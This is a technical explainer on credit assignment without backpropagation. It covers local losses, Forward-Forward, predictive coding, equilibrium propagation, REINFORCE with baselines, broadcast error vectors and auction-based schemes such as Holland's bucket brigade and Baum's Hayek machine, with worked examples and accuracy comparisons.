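*Brain-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Ororbia, 2023) classifies alternatives to backpropagation by where their learning signals come from. In greedy layer-wise training, the signal comes from a loss at each layer. The designer attaches a small classifier to the first layer, trains both to predict the label, and then freezes the layer's weights. Each later layer is trained the same way on the output of the layer before it.

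The network's performance depends only on the final classifier's loss, not on the sum of these losses. Each layer's loss leaves out the layer's effect on later layers, which is the externality, as in the one-bit example. The local update doesn't approach backpropagation's in any general limit. The two updates agree for the final layer, given the same inputs and loss, and for the whole network only if the designer treats it as a single block.

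The Forward-Forward algorithm, which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022, uses a different local loss. The network processes an image with its correct label and, in a separate forward pass, an image with a wrong label. Each layer calculates its "goodness", usually the sum of its squared activities, and learns to make it high for correct pairs and low for wrong ones. If $g^+$ and $g^-$ are the two values and $\tau$ is a threshold, the layer's loss is

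$$-\log \sigma(g^+ - \tau) - \log\left[1 - \sigma(g^- - \tau)\right],$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. With a threshold of 3, activities of 1 and 2 on the correct pair give a goodness of 5, and activities of 1 and 1 on the wrong pair give 2. The loss is 0.44. The layer can reduce it without an error signal from later layers. It normally rescales its activities before passing them on, so that the next layer can't simply copy its goodness.

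To classify a new image, the original version adds up the layers' goodness values for each possible label and chooses the label with the highest total. Although this total determines the answer, each layer trains on its own loss, which doesn't account for the layer's effect on later layers. As with greedy training, the updates don't match backpropagation's in any general limit.

Giving each layer credit for the goodness accumulated so far can also leave later layers with almost no training signal. If earlier layers have already raised the total to 5 above the threshold on a correct pair, more goodness reduces the loss at a rate of only 0.007, compared with 0.5 at the threshold. *Cumulative-Goodness Free-Riding in Forward-Forward Networks* (2026) calls this free-riding "real, repairable, but not accuracy-dominant", so fixing it doesn't remove the main limit on accuracy.

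### Predictive coding

In predictive coding, each layer has a prediction error to reduce. Let $h_k$ be the activity of layer $k$, and $f_k(\theta_k, h_{k-1})$ the activity predicted from the layer below. The network's energy is the sum of the squared errors:

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \lVert h_k - f_k(\theta_k, h_{k-1})\rVert^2.$$

After an ordinary forward pass, every activity equals its prediction, so the energy is zero even if the network's answer is wrong. In the chain, the energy is 0 while the loss is 0.5. The local errors add up exactly to the energy, but the energy doesn't yet depend on the target.

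The nudging version of the algorithm adds the target by minimising $F = E + \beta C$, where $C$ is the loss at the output and $\beta$ is a small number. The network first makes a forward pass. It then keeps its weights fixed and adjusts its activities until they reach a minimum of $F$. Finally, each layer changes its weights to reduce its own remaining error.

For the chain, the settled errors are

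$$e_1 = \frac{-3\beta}{1+10\beta}, \qquad e_2 = \frac{-\beta}{1+10\beta}.$$

Divided by $\beta$, they approach −3 and −1 as $\beta$ shrinks, which are the error signals that backpropagation calculated for the hidden unit and the output. The next table shows the resulting weight updates, also divided by $\beta$. The centred version averages the results of nudging the output towards the target and away from it.

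| Method | Update for $w$ | Update for $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 0.1$ | −1.50 | −0.93 |
| $\beta = 0.01$ | −2.73 | −1.79 |
| $\beta = 0.001$ | −2.97 | −1.98 |
| $\beta = 0.01$, centred | −3.03 | −2.03 |
| Backpropagation | −3.00 | −2.00 |

The settled value of $F/\beta$ is $0.5/(1+10\beta)$, which approaches the true loss of 0.5 as $\beta$ approaches 0. The weight updates follow the gradient of this quantity exactly, so they lower an approximation to the global loss even when $\beta$ is not 0.

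With the activities fixed at their settled values, each layer's weights affect only that layer's error, so they have no externality. The EM algorithm handles hidden variables similarly, doing the shared computation before the local updates. Here the shared computation is the settling process, in which the hidden unit balances its own error against $v$ times the output's error. Error information therefore still travels backwards, as in Local Propagation.

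The traditional version of predictive coding fixes the output at the target instead of nudging it. In the chain, this gives updates of −0.30 and −0.17, which pass the inner-product test but are not proportional to the gradient. Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, point out that even fixing the output at a point only slightly closer to the target doesn't generally produce gradient descent.

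### Equilibrium propagation

Equilibrium propagation, introduced by Scellier and Bengio in 2017, extends nudging to other systems that settle by minimising an energy. The system settles once without a nudge and then again with its energy changed by $\beta C$. In the centred version, the system settles under two opposite nudges. The learning rule lowers the energy of the lower-cost state and raises the energy of the higher-cost one.

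For example, suppose two units with activities $s_1$ and $s_2$ have the energy

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}s_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}s_2^2 - s_1 - b\,s_1s_2,$$

with a connection strength $b$ of 0.5. They settle at $s_1 = 1.333$ and $s_2 = 0.667$. The target for $s_2$ is 1, and the cost is half the squared error. With $\beta = 0.1$, nudging towards the target gives activities of 1.353 and 0.706, whose product is 0.955. Nudging away gives 1.308 and 0.615, whose product is 0.805. The difference divided by $2\beta$ is 0.751, close to the global score's true slope in $b$ of 0.741. The connection can estimate this slope from the activities at its two ends, as long as it can compare the two states.

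The energy is a sum of local terms, and during settling each unit changes its activity to reduce the whole sum rather than a separate term of its own. The direction of each change depends only on the terms that contain that unit's activity. The estimated gradient becomes exact as $\beta$ approaches zero, provided the system has settled. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) lists a further requirement, that each connection has the same strength in both directions (symmetric weights). Without symmetric weights, the usual energy function doesn't describe how the system settles.

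The cost must also depend on the state in which the system settles, because the nudge moves that state. *PotentialEP* (2026) works around this requirement when training an energy's gradient by using a second energy whose settled state encodes that gradient. It applies equilibrium propagation to generative models at the scale of the CIFAR image data sets.

### Accuracy compared with backpropagation

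Greedy training can come close to backpropagation on small images. In *Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), two greedy baselines that trained ResNet-18 in eight blocks reached about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 70% on the harder CIFAR-100. The paper reports that its own local objective did better and was the only layer-wise method comparable to end-to-end training.

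Widening the network also helps local training. *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation* (2026) studied self-supervised learning, where the training signal comes from the images rather than from labels. The gap between greedy training and backpropagation shrank as the networks became wider, and greedy training did better in the widest Conv4 network. The deeper Conv8 networks showed a similar trend, but the researchers couldn't train ones wide enough to see greedy training overtake backpropagation. These results fit the idea that a wider layer can keep more of the information that later layers could use, although the comparison doesn't establish that this is the cause.

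Forward-Forward has improved quickly. Hinton's original tests on CIFAR-10 had error rates of 41% to 46%, compared with 37% to 39% for backpropagation. In July 2025, *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) reported a gap with backpropagation of about 10 to 20 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and no known successful extension to very deep networks or more complex data. Two months later, Gong, Staszewski and Xu (2025), in *Adaptive Spatial Goodness Encoding*, reported 51.58% accuracy on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. *Forward-Only Convolutional Neural Networks with Learnable Channel-Class Assignment* (2026) reported 89.37% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 17 layers and 49.87% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. It also cites 95.52% on CIFAR-10 for a block-wise method with 152 layers.

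Some Forward-Forward variants, including one in *Reshaping the Forward-Forward Algorithm with a Similarity-Based Objective* (2025), nearly match backpropagation on simple networks. But backpropagation can be easier to match on a simple network because its own accuracy is lower there. In the next table, backpropagation scores 57.63% on CIFAR-10 with a multilayer perceptron (a stack of fully connected layers) and 90.44% with ResNet-18. All figures are the percentage of images for which the top prediction was correct.

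| Method and source | Data | Network | Accuracy | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-Forward variant, *Reshaping the Forward-Forward Algorithm with a Similarity-Based Objective* | CIFAR-10 | Multilayer perceptron | 56.22 | 57.63 |
| Standard predictive coding, *Augmented Lagrangian Predictive Coding* | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 55.93 | 90.44 |
| Predictive coding with multipliers, same source | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 74.18 | 90.44 |
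| Predictive coding with multipliers, same source | Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 19.72 | 44.93 |
| Predictive coding with centred nudging, Kerjan and colleagues | ImageNet | VGG10 (10 layers) | 66.19 | 67.65 |

The best large-scale result in the table comes from Kerjan and colleagues, who trained a predictive coding network with equilibrium propagation, so it counts as evidence for both methods. E P and Srinivasan (2025) used equilibrium propagation to train a different kind of network, with 13 layers, and report 93.92% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in *Scaling Equilibrium Propagation to Deeper Neural Network Architectures*. They describe this as comparable to the equivalent network trained with backpropagation and about 3.5 percentage points above the previous best.

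The poor ResNet-18 results show that matching backpropagation in some theoretical limit doesn't guarantee good performance in practice. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) also found that standard predictive coding approached or matched backpropagation in shallow networks but did badly in deeper ones. Changing both the settling process and the weight updates restored predictive coding's accuracy in a ten-layer network.

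Kerjan and colleagues' experiments suggest some reasons their method worked. Fixing the output worked about as well as nudging it on CIFAR-100, but nudging with a cross-entropy loss (the negative log score) did much better on a low-resolution version of ImageNet. The nudge must be small enough to give an accurate gradient, yet large enough that the computer's limited numerical precision doesn't erase it in the earlier layers. In a five-layer network, nudge strengths $\beta$ from 0.0002 to 0.1 worked about equally well with at least four rounds of settling. The best number of rounds was the number of layers, which gives the nudge time to reach the input.

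Gong and colleagues' 51.58% on ImageNet is well below the 67.65% that backpropagation achieved in Kerjan and colleagues' experiment. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but the ImageNet result closest to backpropagation's comes from a method that estimates the backpropagation gradient.

Local updates also don't guarantee more efficient training. *Energy-Efficient Deep Learning Without Backpropagation* (2025) found that Forward-Forward came within about one percentage point of backpropagation's accuracy on multilayer perceptrons but used 4.1 to 6.3 times as much energy. Another forward-only method, CaFo, lost 18.8 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and also used more energy. A third, MF, had competitive accuracy and used fewer resources per pass. Kerjan and colleagues used ordinary graphics processors for their experiments and say it remains unclear whether physical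 hardware could run their settling process efficiently.

### When local scores conflict

The methods above either ignore the effects between layers or settle them through a shared energy. If components instead pursue opposing scores, learning may never settle. Suppose one component controls $x$ and has the score $xy$, while another controls $y$ and has the score $-xy$. Each follows its own gradient, so a simultaneous step of size $\eta$ gives

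$$x \leftarrow x + \eta y, \qquad y \leftarrow y - \eta x.$$

If the steps are infinitely small, the pair circles the point (0, 0) forever. With $\eta = 0.1$, it spirals outwards and is about 37% further from the centre after 63 steps, roughly one revolution. The two scores always add up to zero, so none of this movement improves the total.

Trouble can also arise without opposing interests. In *Smooth markets*, Balduzzi, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020) consider one component that controls $x$ and has the score $xy - \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}x^2$, and another that controls $y$ and has the score $xy - \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}y^2$, where $\epsilon$ is small. Each score has a finite peak in its component's own variable, but when both variables start at 1, each one's growth drives the other's. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and gradient steps of size 0.1, both exceed 70 after 50 steps.

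Their proposal is to restrict how components affect one another. In a smooth market, component $i$ has the score

$$\pi_i = f_i(w_i) + \sum_{j \ne i} g_{ij}(w_i, w_j), \qquad g_{ij} + g_{ji} = 0.$$

The first term depends only on the component's own parameters. Each of the others represents an interaction between two components, in which one's gain is the other's loss. Some generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another is trained to detect fakes, have this structure.

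Balduzzi and colleagues prove three results for components that follow their own gradients in continuous time:

- A point where learning stops is stable exactly when it is a local Nash equilibrium, so that any small change by one component alone lowers its score.
- Components that start close enough to a stable point converge to it, even if they learn at different speeds. If every score is strictly concave in its component's own parameters, they converge to a Nash equilibrium at any positive learning rates.
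- Learning stays within finite bounds if every component has diminishing returns once its parameters are large enough.

Subtracting $\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}x^2$ and $\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}y^2$ from the circling components' scores turns the circle into an inward spiral. The guarantees cover continuous learning, so they don't ensure convergence at every step size. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the pair converges with steps of 0.1 but diverges with steps of 0.3.

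Tolerance for different learning speeds matters because common training algorithms adjust each parameter's step size separately. Balduzzi and colleagues compare this smooth market with a game in which only one component's score depends on the other. In their simulation with slightly noisy gradients, slowing the independent component by a factor of eight made that game unstable but hardly affected the smooth market. If all the layers learn at once, layer-wise training has a similar one-way dependence, since later layers depend on earlier ones but send no gradient back. Training one layer at a time avoids the problem by keeping the earlier layers fixed.

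None of these results guarantees a good global score. When the designer adds up the scores in a smooth market, the trades cancel and only $\sum_i f_i(w_i)$ remains, but each component still takes its trades into account when it learns. For instance, let the scores be

$$\pi_1 = -\tfrac{1}{2}(x-1)^2 + xy, \qquad \pi_2 = -\tfrac{1}{2}(y-1)^2 - xy.$$

The sum of the two components' scores is highest at $x = y = 1$, where it is 0. But there the second component can raise its own score by reducing $y$, because this reduces its payment to the first. The components settle at $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, where the sum falls to −0.5. This equilibrium is stable at any combination of learning speeds.

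## Why not pay every component the global score?

Conflicts like the one in the last example disappear if every component receives the global score. Both components would then maximise $-\tfrac{1}{2}(x-1)^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(y-1)^2$, and they would settle at $x = y = 1$, where this sum is highest. Each component's score includes its entire effect on the system, so no externality is left out. The designer needs no prices or model of the network and only has to broadcast one number after each trial.

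But, as in the bar problem, each component's own effect is hard to distinguish from the effects of the others. Suppose each of $N$ units contributes +1 or −1 to the reward, independently and with equal probability, and the reward $R$ is the sum. The variance of the reward is $N$, so the correlation between one unit's contribution $c_i$ and the reward is

$$\mathrm{corr}(c_i, R) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

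With 10,000 units, the correlation between one unit's contribution and the reward is 0.01. Multiplying the two on each trial gives an estimate that averages 1, the unit's true effect, but has a standard deviation of about 100. It would take about 40,000 trials for the average to reach twice its standard error. All the units can learn from the same trials, so they don't each need their own set. Still, backpropagation would calculate every unit's effect in one backward pass.

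A signal can be perfectly aligned with the global objective and still carry too little information to learn from. Chung (2020), in *Learning by Competition of Self-Interested Reinforcement Learning Agents*, considers a broadcast reward impractical for training deep networks for this reason.

### REINFORCE

*Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) developed REINFORCE, the standard way to learn from a broadcast reward, for networks of units that behave randomly. The idea of networks whose random units learn from reward is older, and *Asynchronous Coagent Networks* (2019) traces stochastic neural networks back at least to a machine that Marvin Minsky built in 1951.

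Consider one unit in a network without loops. It receives inputs $x_j$ through weights $w_j$ and fires ($y = 1$) with probability $p = \sigma(\sum_j w_j x_j)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Let $g(y)$ be the probability of output $y$, and let $Q(y)$ be the average reward when the unit produces that output, given its inputs. The average covers everything the other units might do. The unit's weights affect the reward only through its output, so $Q(y)$ doesn't depend on them. The slope of the expected reward in one weight is therefore

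$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_j}\sum_y g(y)\,Q(y) = \sum_y \frac{\partial g(y)}{\partial w_j}\,Q(y) = \sum_y g(y)\,\frac{\partial \ln g(y)}{\partial w_j}\,Q(y) = \mathbb{E}\left[R\,\frac{\partial \ln g(y)}{\partial w_j}\right].$$

The middle step uses the fact that the slope of a logarithm is the slope of the function divided by its value. The last expression is an average over trials, so the unit can estimate it from what happens on each one. For a logistic unit, $\partial \ln g(y)/\partial w_j = (y - p)x_j$, which gives the rule

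$$\Delta w_j = \alpha\,(R - b)(y - p)\,x_j.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $b$ is a baseline, a number that the unit subtracts from the reward. The baseline doesn't change the average update as long as it doesn't depend on the unit's output. The probabilities $g(y)$ always add up to 1, so their slopes add up to 0, and the baseline's contribution averages to 0.

Each unit can compute its update from the broadcast reward and information available at the unit. If all units use the same learning rate $\alpha$, their average update is $\alpha$ times the gradient of the expected reward, so the gradient estimate is unbiased up to that factor. A unit doesn't need to know which other units it connects to. Williams identifies this as the main difference from backpropagation, which uses the known effects of units on one another to predict whole chains of effects.

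Williams notes that a single unit with two possible outputs can settle permanently on the worse one, even though its unbiased updates always move it towards the better one on average. He also describes REINFORCE as "generally very slow even when it succeeds".

### What a baseline can remove

Suppose a unit has one input of 1 and fires with probability 0.7. The reward is 5 if it fires and 3 if it stays silent, so the true slope of the expected reward with respect to the unit's weight is 0.7 × 0.3 × (5 − 3) = 0.42. The table shows the updates for three baselines, with a learning rate of 1.

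| Baseline | Update if it fires | Update if silent | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | −2.10 | 0.42 | 1.65 |
| 4.4 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| 3.6 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0 |

Without a baseline, the unit becomes more likely to stay silent each time it does so, because even the smaller reward is positive. A few silent trials in a row could push it towards the wrong choice. A baseline of 4.4, the average reward, prevents this and requires only a running average of past rewards. The best baseline is 3.6, which weights each reward by the probability of the other output (0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 3). It removes the noise completely, but calculating it requires both rewards. Williams cites a 1990 study by Dayan in which learning seemed to be only slightly faster with a variance-minimising baseline than with the average reward.

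In this example, the unit's own choice is the only source of noise. With 10,000 units, the average reward is already zero, so subtracting it changes nothing. A baseline can remove the noise from the other units only if it depends on what they did, as the term a difference reward subtracts does.

In *Structural Credit Assignment in Neural Networks using Reinforcement Learning*, Gupta, Mihucz and colleagues (2021) tested three baselines that did not have this information. One was a running average of the network's loss. Another predicted the loss from the network's input, and the third predicted it separately for each layer from that layer's input. They trained networks with one or two hidden layers of 64 units on MNIST and house prices. Backpropagation outperformed REINFORCE on both tasks, whichever baseline REINFORCE used.

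Gupta and colleagues then ran the random network up to 50 times on each example and averaged the resulting updates. With 50 runs, a two-layer network learned nearly as fast as with backpropagation. The reward was therefore moving the units towards good solutions, but noise was slowing the learning. Repeating every example 50 times requires coordination across the network, so they used this only as a diagnostic.

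### Quieter units and learned critics

The noise would also shrink if the other units behaved less randomly. Gupta and colleagues tried reducing the randomness during training, both on a fixed schedule and by letting each unit learn its own level, but neither improved performance. This may be because a nearly deterministic unit makes very large updates when it does something unusual. Binary units worked better because they could become deterministic as they learned. A three-layer binary network exceeded 99% accuracy on MNIST, matching backpropagation, but needed about 10,000 passes through the training data.

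Another approach gives each layer a critic, which learns to predict the final reward from the layer's input and output. The layer then learns from this prediction instead of the noisy reward. An ordinary critic predicts the reward given what later layers currently do, including their random mistakes. Gupta and colleagues also trained critics to predict the reward if the later layers made their best choices. These critics did better than the ordinary ones but worse than plain REINFORCE, probably because their predictions contained systematic errors. The critics that worked best were also much larger than the layers they trained, with 1,024 units compared to 64.

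REINFORCE did have an advantage when successive training examples were very similar. On a task with adjustable similarity, backpropagation performed better when examples were independent. At maximum similarity, backpropagation failed to learn, while REINFORCE kept improving. At slightly lower similarity, backpropagation eventually caught up.

### Learning the gradient from noise

The units can also use noise to learn how to carry errors backwards. In Lansdell, Prakash and Kording (2019), in *Learning to Solve the Credit Assignment Problem*, each unit adds a small random amount $c\,\xi$ to its activity, where $\xi$ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The network compares the resulting loss $\tilde{L}$ with the loss $L$ without noise. The unit's estimate of the slope of the loss in its activity is

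$$\hat\lambda = (\tilde{L} - L)\,\frac{\xi}{c}.$$

In the two-weight chain, the hidden output was 2, the second weight was 3 and the target was 5. With $c = 0.01$ and $\xi = 1$, noise raises the hidden output by 0.01 and the loss from 0.5 to 0.53045. The estimated slope is 3.045, close to the true slope of 3.

In a large network, noise from the other units would make this estimate unreliable, as it does under REINFORCE. Lansdell and colleagues therefore use the estimate to train a separate set of feedback weights, which predict the slope from the output error, rather than to change the forward weights directly. In the chain, the output error is 1 and the slope is 3. If the target were 4, the output error would be 2 and the slope 6. The ratio of slope to error is 3 in both cases, so the network can average noisy estimates from many examples into one feedback weight. The feedback weights then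 supply the error signals for ordinary gradient updates.

This requires more than a broadcast reward. Each unit must have access to its own noise, the network must evaluate the loss with and without noise (otherwise the estimate is noisier), and feedback connections must carry the output error. Lansdell and colleagues prove that the feedback weights converge to the correct values as the noise shrinks, but only for networks with one hidden layer or deep linear networks. The proofs also assume fixed forward weights, whereas the experiments trained the forward and feedback weights together.

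On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network trained with the method reached 74.8% accuracy, compared with 76.9% for backpropagation and 72.4% for direct feedback alignment, which sends the output error to each layer through fixed random weights. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 48.1%, 51.2% and 47.3%. The method did better than backpropagation at compressing MNIST digits into two numbers and reconstructing them. Part of that gain may come from the noise itself, since adding noise to the units also helped backpropagation on this task.

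### Broadcasting an error for each class

A network that classifies images has one error per class, and the system can broadcast these errors separately instead of combining them into one reward. Whether each unit can use them to determine which way to change depends on the network. With one output and only positive weights after the first layer, as in Kickback, the sign of the output error gives every unit the right direction. With several classes, a hidden unit may support both the correct answer and a wrong one, so the right direction depends on which effect is stronger.

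Clark, Abbott and Chung (2021), in *Credit Assignment Through Broadcasting a Global Error Vector*, avoid this problem by giving each unit one number per class, so with ten classes each unit holds ten numbers. After the first layer, each connection multiplies all ten by the same nonnegative weight. A gate at each unit either passes on all ten numbers or blocks them all. A small change in a unit's number for "cat" therefore affects only the "cat" output, unless it switches a gate.

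Let $a_{j\mu}$ be sending unit $j$'s number for class $\mu$, and let $e_\mu$ be the slope of the loss in the output for that class. Let $G_i$ be 1 if receiving unit $i$'s gate is open and 0 if it is closed. The learning rule is

$$\Delta w_{ij} \propto -G_i \sum_\mu a_{j\mu}\,e_\mu.$$

Suppose a network assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 to three classes, and the first class is correct. Under the logarithmic score, the broadcast errors are −0.8, 0.7 and 0.1. If the sending unit's numbers are 1, 0.5 and 0, multiplying each error by the matching number and adding the results gives −0.8 + 0.35 = −0.45, so the weight increases if the receiver's gate is open. Backpropagation would also multiply this sum by the receiver's total influence on the output. Under a mild extra assumption, the weights make that influence positive, so the broadcast rule changes the weight in the same direction as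 backpropagation, though possibly by the wrong amount.

The broadcast is also much smaller than a full set of prices. For ten classes and 50,000 examples, the broadcast has 500,000 numbers, while a full set of prices for 1,000 hidden units has 50 million. The next table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. Conventional networks have ordinary units and unrestricted weights.

| Network | Error broadcast | Backpropagation, same network | Backpropagation, conventional network |
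|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 52.38 | 52.97 | 54.31 |
| Convolutional | 66.26 | 69.15 | 71.20 |
| Locally connected | 58.92 | 58.99 | 67.68 |

Within the same network, the broadcast loses little accuracy. The gap may be larger for the convolutional network because it reuses each weight at many positions in the image, which breaks the guarantee about direction. The guarantee also applies only to single examples, whereas the experiments averaged updates over batches. In the locally connected network, which looks at small patches without reusing weights, the restrictions on units and weights reduced accuracy far more than the learning rule did.

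*Error-driven Input Modulation* (2022) criticises the method for working only in this special class of networks. A forward pass also takes more computation as the number of outputs grows, so 1,000 classes would require a lot of it. Clark and colleagues suggest giving each class a binary code, which would reduce 1,000 outputs to ten. In a brain, ten errors might require ten separate chemical signals, or one signal that takes ten values in succession.

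### Removing correlations with the error

In *Score Broadcast and Decorrelation*, Uzun, Erdogan and colleagues (2026) broadcast the same kind of error in ordinary networks. Their "score" is the slope of the loss at the network's output, which for classification is the predicted probability minus the actual result.

Their method relies on the fact that the errors of the best possible forecast are uncorrelated with anything the network could calculate from its input. Uzun and colleagues prove this for the logarithmic score and a broad family of other losses, including other proper scoring rules under suitable conditions. For example, suppose it rains on half of all days, and a network always forecasts a 0.5 chance. One hidden unit is active only when the barometer is low, which happens on half of all days, and it rains on 80% of those. The average error on those days is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so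 the unit's activity multiplied by the error averages −0.15 over all days. If the network instead forecasts 0.8 when the barometer is low, the average product is zero.

Each layer therefore learns to reduce these correlations. Let $h$ be the layer's activities, $\delta$ the broadcast errors and $C = \mathbb{E}[h\,\delta^{\top}]$ the table of average products, which the layer estimates from recent examples. Its local loss is half the sum of the squared entries of $C$. In the simplest version, the update for a connection from unit $j$ in the previous layer to unit $i$ is

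$$\Delta w_{ij} \propto -\,(C\delta)_i\, f'(u_i)\, h_j,$$

where $u_i$ is the unit's total input and $f'$ is the slope of its activation function.

The rule treats the broadcast errors as fixed, because calculating the layer's effect on them would require signals from later layers. This matters because the barometer unit could also remove its correlation by going silent, which wouldn't improve the forecast. Uncorrelated errors guarantee an optimal forecast only if the features are rich enough to approximate any function of the input and the expected loss is convex in the outputs. The experiments include extra terms that regularise the activities. Uzun and colleagues also measured a positive alignment between their updates and backpropagation's gradients, but didn't prove that the practical rule converges.

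The amount of information broadcast is a limit here too. With ten classes, the table of correlations has rank at most ten, however many units the layer contains. Uzun and colleagues therefore broadcast extra copies of the errors multiplied by the network's predicted probabilities, which increases the signal from ten numbers to 30. Like the original errors, these copies average zero for the best forecast.

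| Data | Original broadcast (%) | Expanded broadcast (%) | Backpropagation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 69.2 | 70.0 | 78.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 28.3 | 31.4 | 39.9 |

The expansion helped more on Tiny ImageNet, where direct feedback alignment reached only 17.5% accuracy and Clark and colleagues' method 18.8%. Making the CIFAR-10 network four times as wide raised accuracy to 74.5% with the expanded broadcast and 83.1% with backpropagation, so the gap stayed about the same. The gap was much larger in a wide 20-layer residual network, where an extended version of the method reached 75.9% and backpropagation 94.5%.

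## Can components assign credit by auction?

A broadcast score gives every component the same credit, including those that contributed nothing. In an auction, each component stores a number that serves as its money. It pays for the right to act, then receives what the next component pays to act in the resulting situation. Each payment involves only two components, so the system needs no broadcast and no backward pass.

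### The bucket brigade

John Holland proposed the first well-known scheme of this kind for systems made of many simple rules. Each rule has a condition and an action, and some rules send messages that trigger others. In *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, Holland (1985) gives each rule a strength, which serves as its wealth. When the conditions of several rules hold, each bids a fraction of its strength, and more specific rules bid a larger fraction. Only the highest bidders act, and they pay their bids to the rules whose messages triggered them.

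Suppose a robot earns 100 by leaving a room. Rule A picks up a key, rule B unlocks the door and rule C walks through it. Each rule starts with a strength of 100 and bids 20% of its strength. On the first run, A and B each pay 20 and receive 20. C pays 20 to B and receives the reward of 100, so its strength rises to 180.

| Run | A's bid | B's bid | C's bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
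| 2 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 36.0 |
| 3 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 48.8 |
| 4 | 20.6 | 28.3 | 59.0 |
| 11 | 45.8 | 69.9 | 91.4 |
| 21 | 83.5 | 94.5 | 99.1 |

On the second run, C bids 36, so B makes a profit of 16. A makes its first profit on the third run. All three bids approach 100, where each rule pays as much as it receives. A's bid then matches the value of picking up the key, although A has no information about the door or the reward.

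Holland notes that credit takes about $n$ runs to travel back $n$ steps. He suggests shortening the delay with a rule that stays active throughout a plan, such as "going home". That rule receives part of the final reward. On the next run, it passes some of that reward to the rule that started the plan.

### Rules that collect without contributing

Holland also considers a "parasite", a rule that sends C's trigger message without unlocking the door. C can't act while the door is locked, so the parasite pays its bid and receives nothing. After ten such runs, its strength would fall from 100 to about 11.

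He leaves open what happens if the parasite fires at the same time as the useful rule. In his simplest version, C splits its bid equally among the rules that sent the message. Suppose a useless rule D fires whenever B does. Once C bids 100, B and D receive 50 each, and their own bids settle at 50. D survives, although the robot would do just as well without it. B's bid is only half of what unlocking the door is worth, so a rival rule that leads to a situation worth 70 could outbid B and take its place.

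The final reward creates a similar problem because all the rules active at that moment share it equally. Suppose a rule acting alongside C damages the robot's cargo, reducing the reward from 100 to 80. That rule receives 40, while C's income falls from 100 to 40. The rule's gain of 40 and its externality of −60 on C add up to the system's loss of 20.

Baum and Durdanovic identify this sharing as a basic flaw in Holland's systems in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (2000), because any rule can profit by being active when the reward arrives, even if its action does harm.

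### Property rights in the Hayek machine

Eric Baum designed the Hayek machine, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, to prevent this. In *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, he proposed that prices should estimate the future reward from using each agent, and that the agent with the highest estimate should act next. In Baum and Durdanovic's version, each agent is a short computer program with its own wealth. It simulates its actions on the current situation, estimates the value of the result and bids that amount, or all its wealth if it has less. The highest bidder pays the previous winner and becomes the only agent that can act.

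The design follows three principles:

- Some agent owns everything. The winner owns the whole world until it sells it, so nobody else can claim a share of the reward.
- Transactions are voluntary. An owner can keep the world by outbidding the others, which costs nothing because it pays itself.
- Transactions conserve money. One agent receives exactly what another pays.

Let $b_t$ be the winning bid at step $t$ and $r_t$ the reward that follows. The winner's profit is $r_t + b_{t+1} - b_t$. Over a sequence of $T$ steps, the payments between agents cancel:

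$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r_t + b_{t+1} - b_t\right) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t - b_1,$$

where $b_{T+1} = 0$ because nobody buys the world after the last step. As with market scoring rules, the agents can't profit as a group merely by trading with one another.

The useless rule D can no longer collect half of C's payment. To get a turn after B unlocks the door, D would have to outbid C, which already bids 100. D would leave the situation unchanged, so C would pay only 100 for it. Agents that make unprofitable trades like this go broke. Baum and Durdanovic conclude that if agents make only profitable trades, a new agent can earn money only by increasing the system's total reward.

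Much of the system's learning happens through selection. Wealthy agents create mutated copies of themselves, give the copies starting capital and usually take a tenth of their profits. The system removes any agent whose wealth falls below its starting capital.

Baum and Durdanovic tested the machine on a puzzle in which it had to copy a target stack of coloured blocks by moving one block at a time between three other stacks. It earned a reward only after completing the copy and declaring it finished. In the best run, the machine solved almost 90% of puzzles with 200-block targets, with hundreds of agents acting in sequence. This run used a hand-coded function that counted how many blocks were already correct. Without it, the machine solved puzzles of about 50 blocks. Even with the counting function and an easier version of the task, a neural network that learned to evaluate positions managed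 only eight blocks.

Breaking the principles made the system much worse. When Baum and Durdanovic let agents create money, the agents learned to exploit this instead of solving puzzles. When money leaked out too quickly, the population collapsed into essentially random programs. In another test, they changed only how winners were chosen, using a lottery with chances proportional to the bids. Those runs never solved puzzles of more than six blocks, even with the counting function.

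### When the winner pays its own bid

The Hayek machine doesn't make honest bidding an agent's best choice. Suppose C values its turn at 100 and the next-highest bid is 60. If C bids 100, it makes no profit. If it bids 61, it wins and makes 39, but B receives only 61 for a situation worth 100. A copy of C could outbid it at 62, so competition can push the price toward 100 even when no agent has a reason to report its value.

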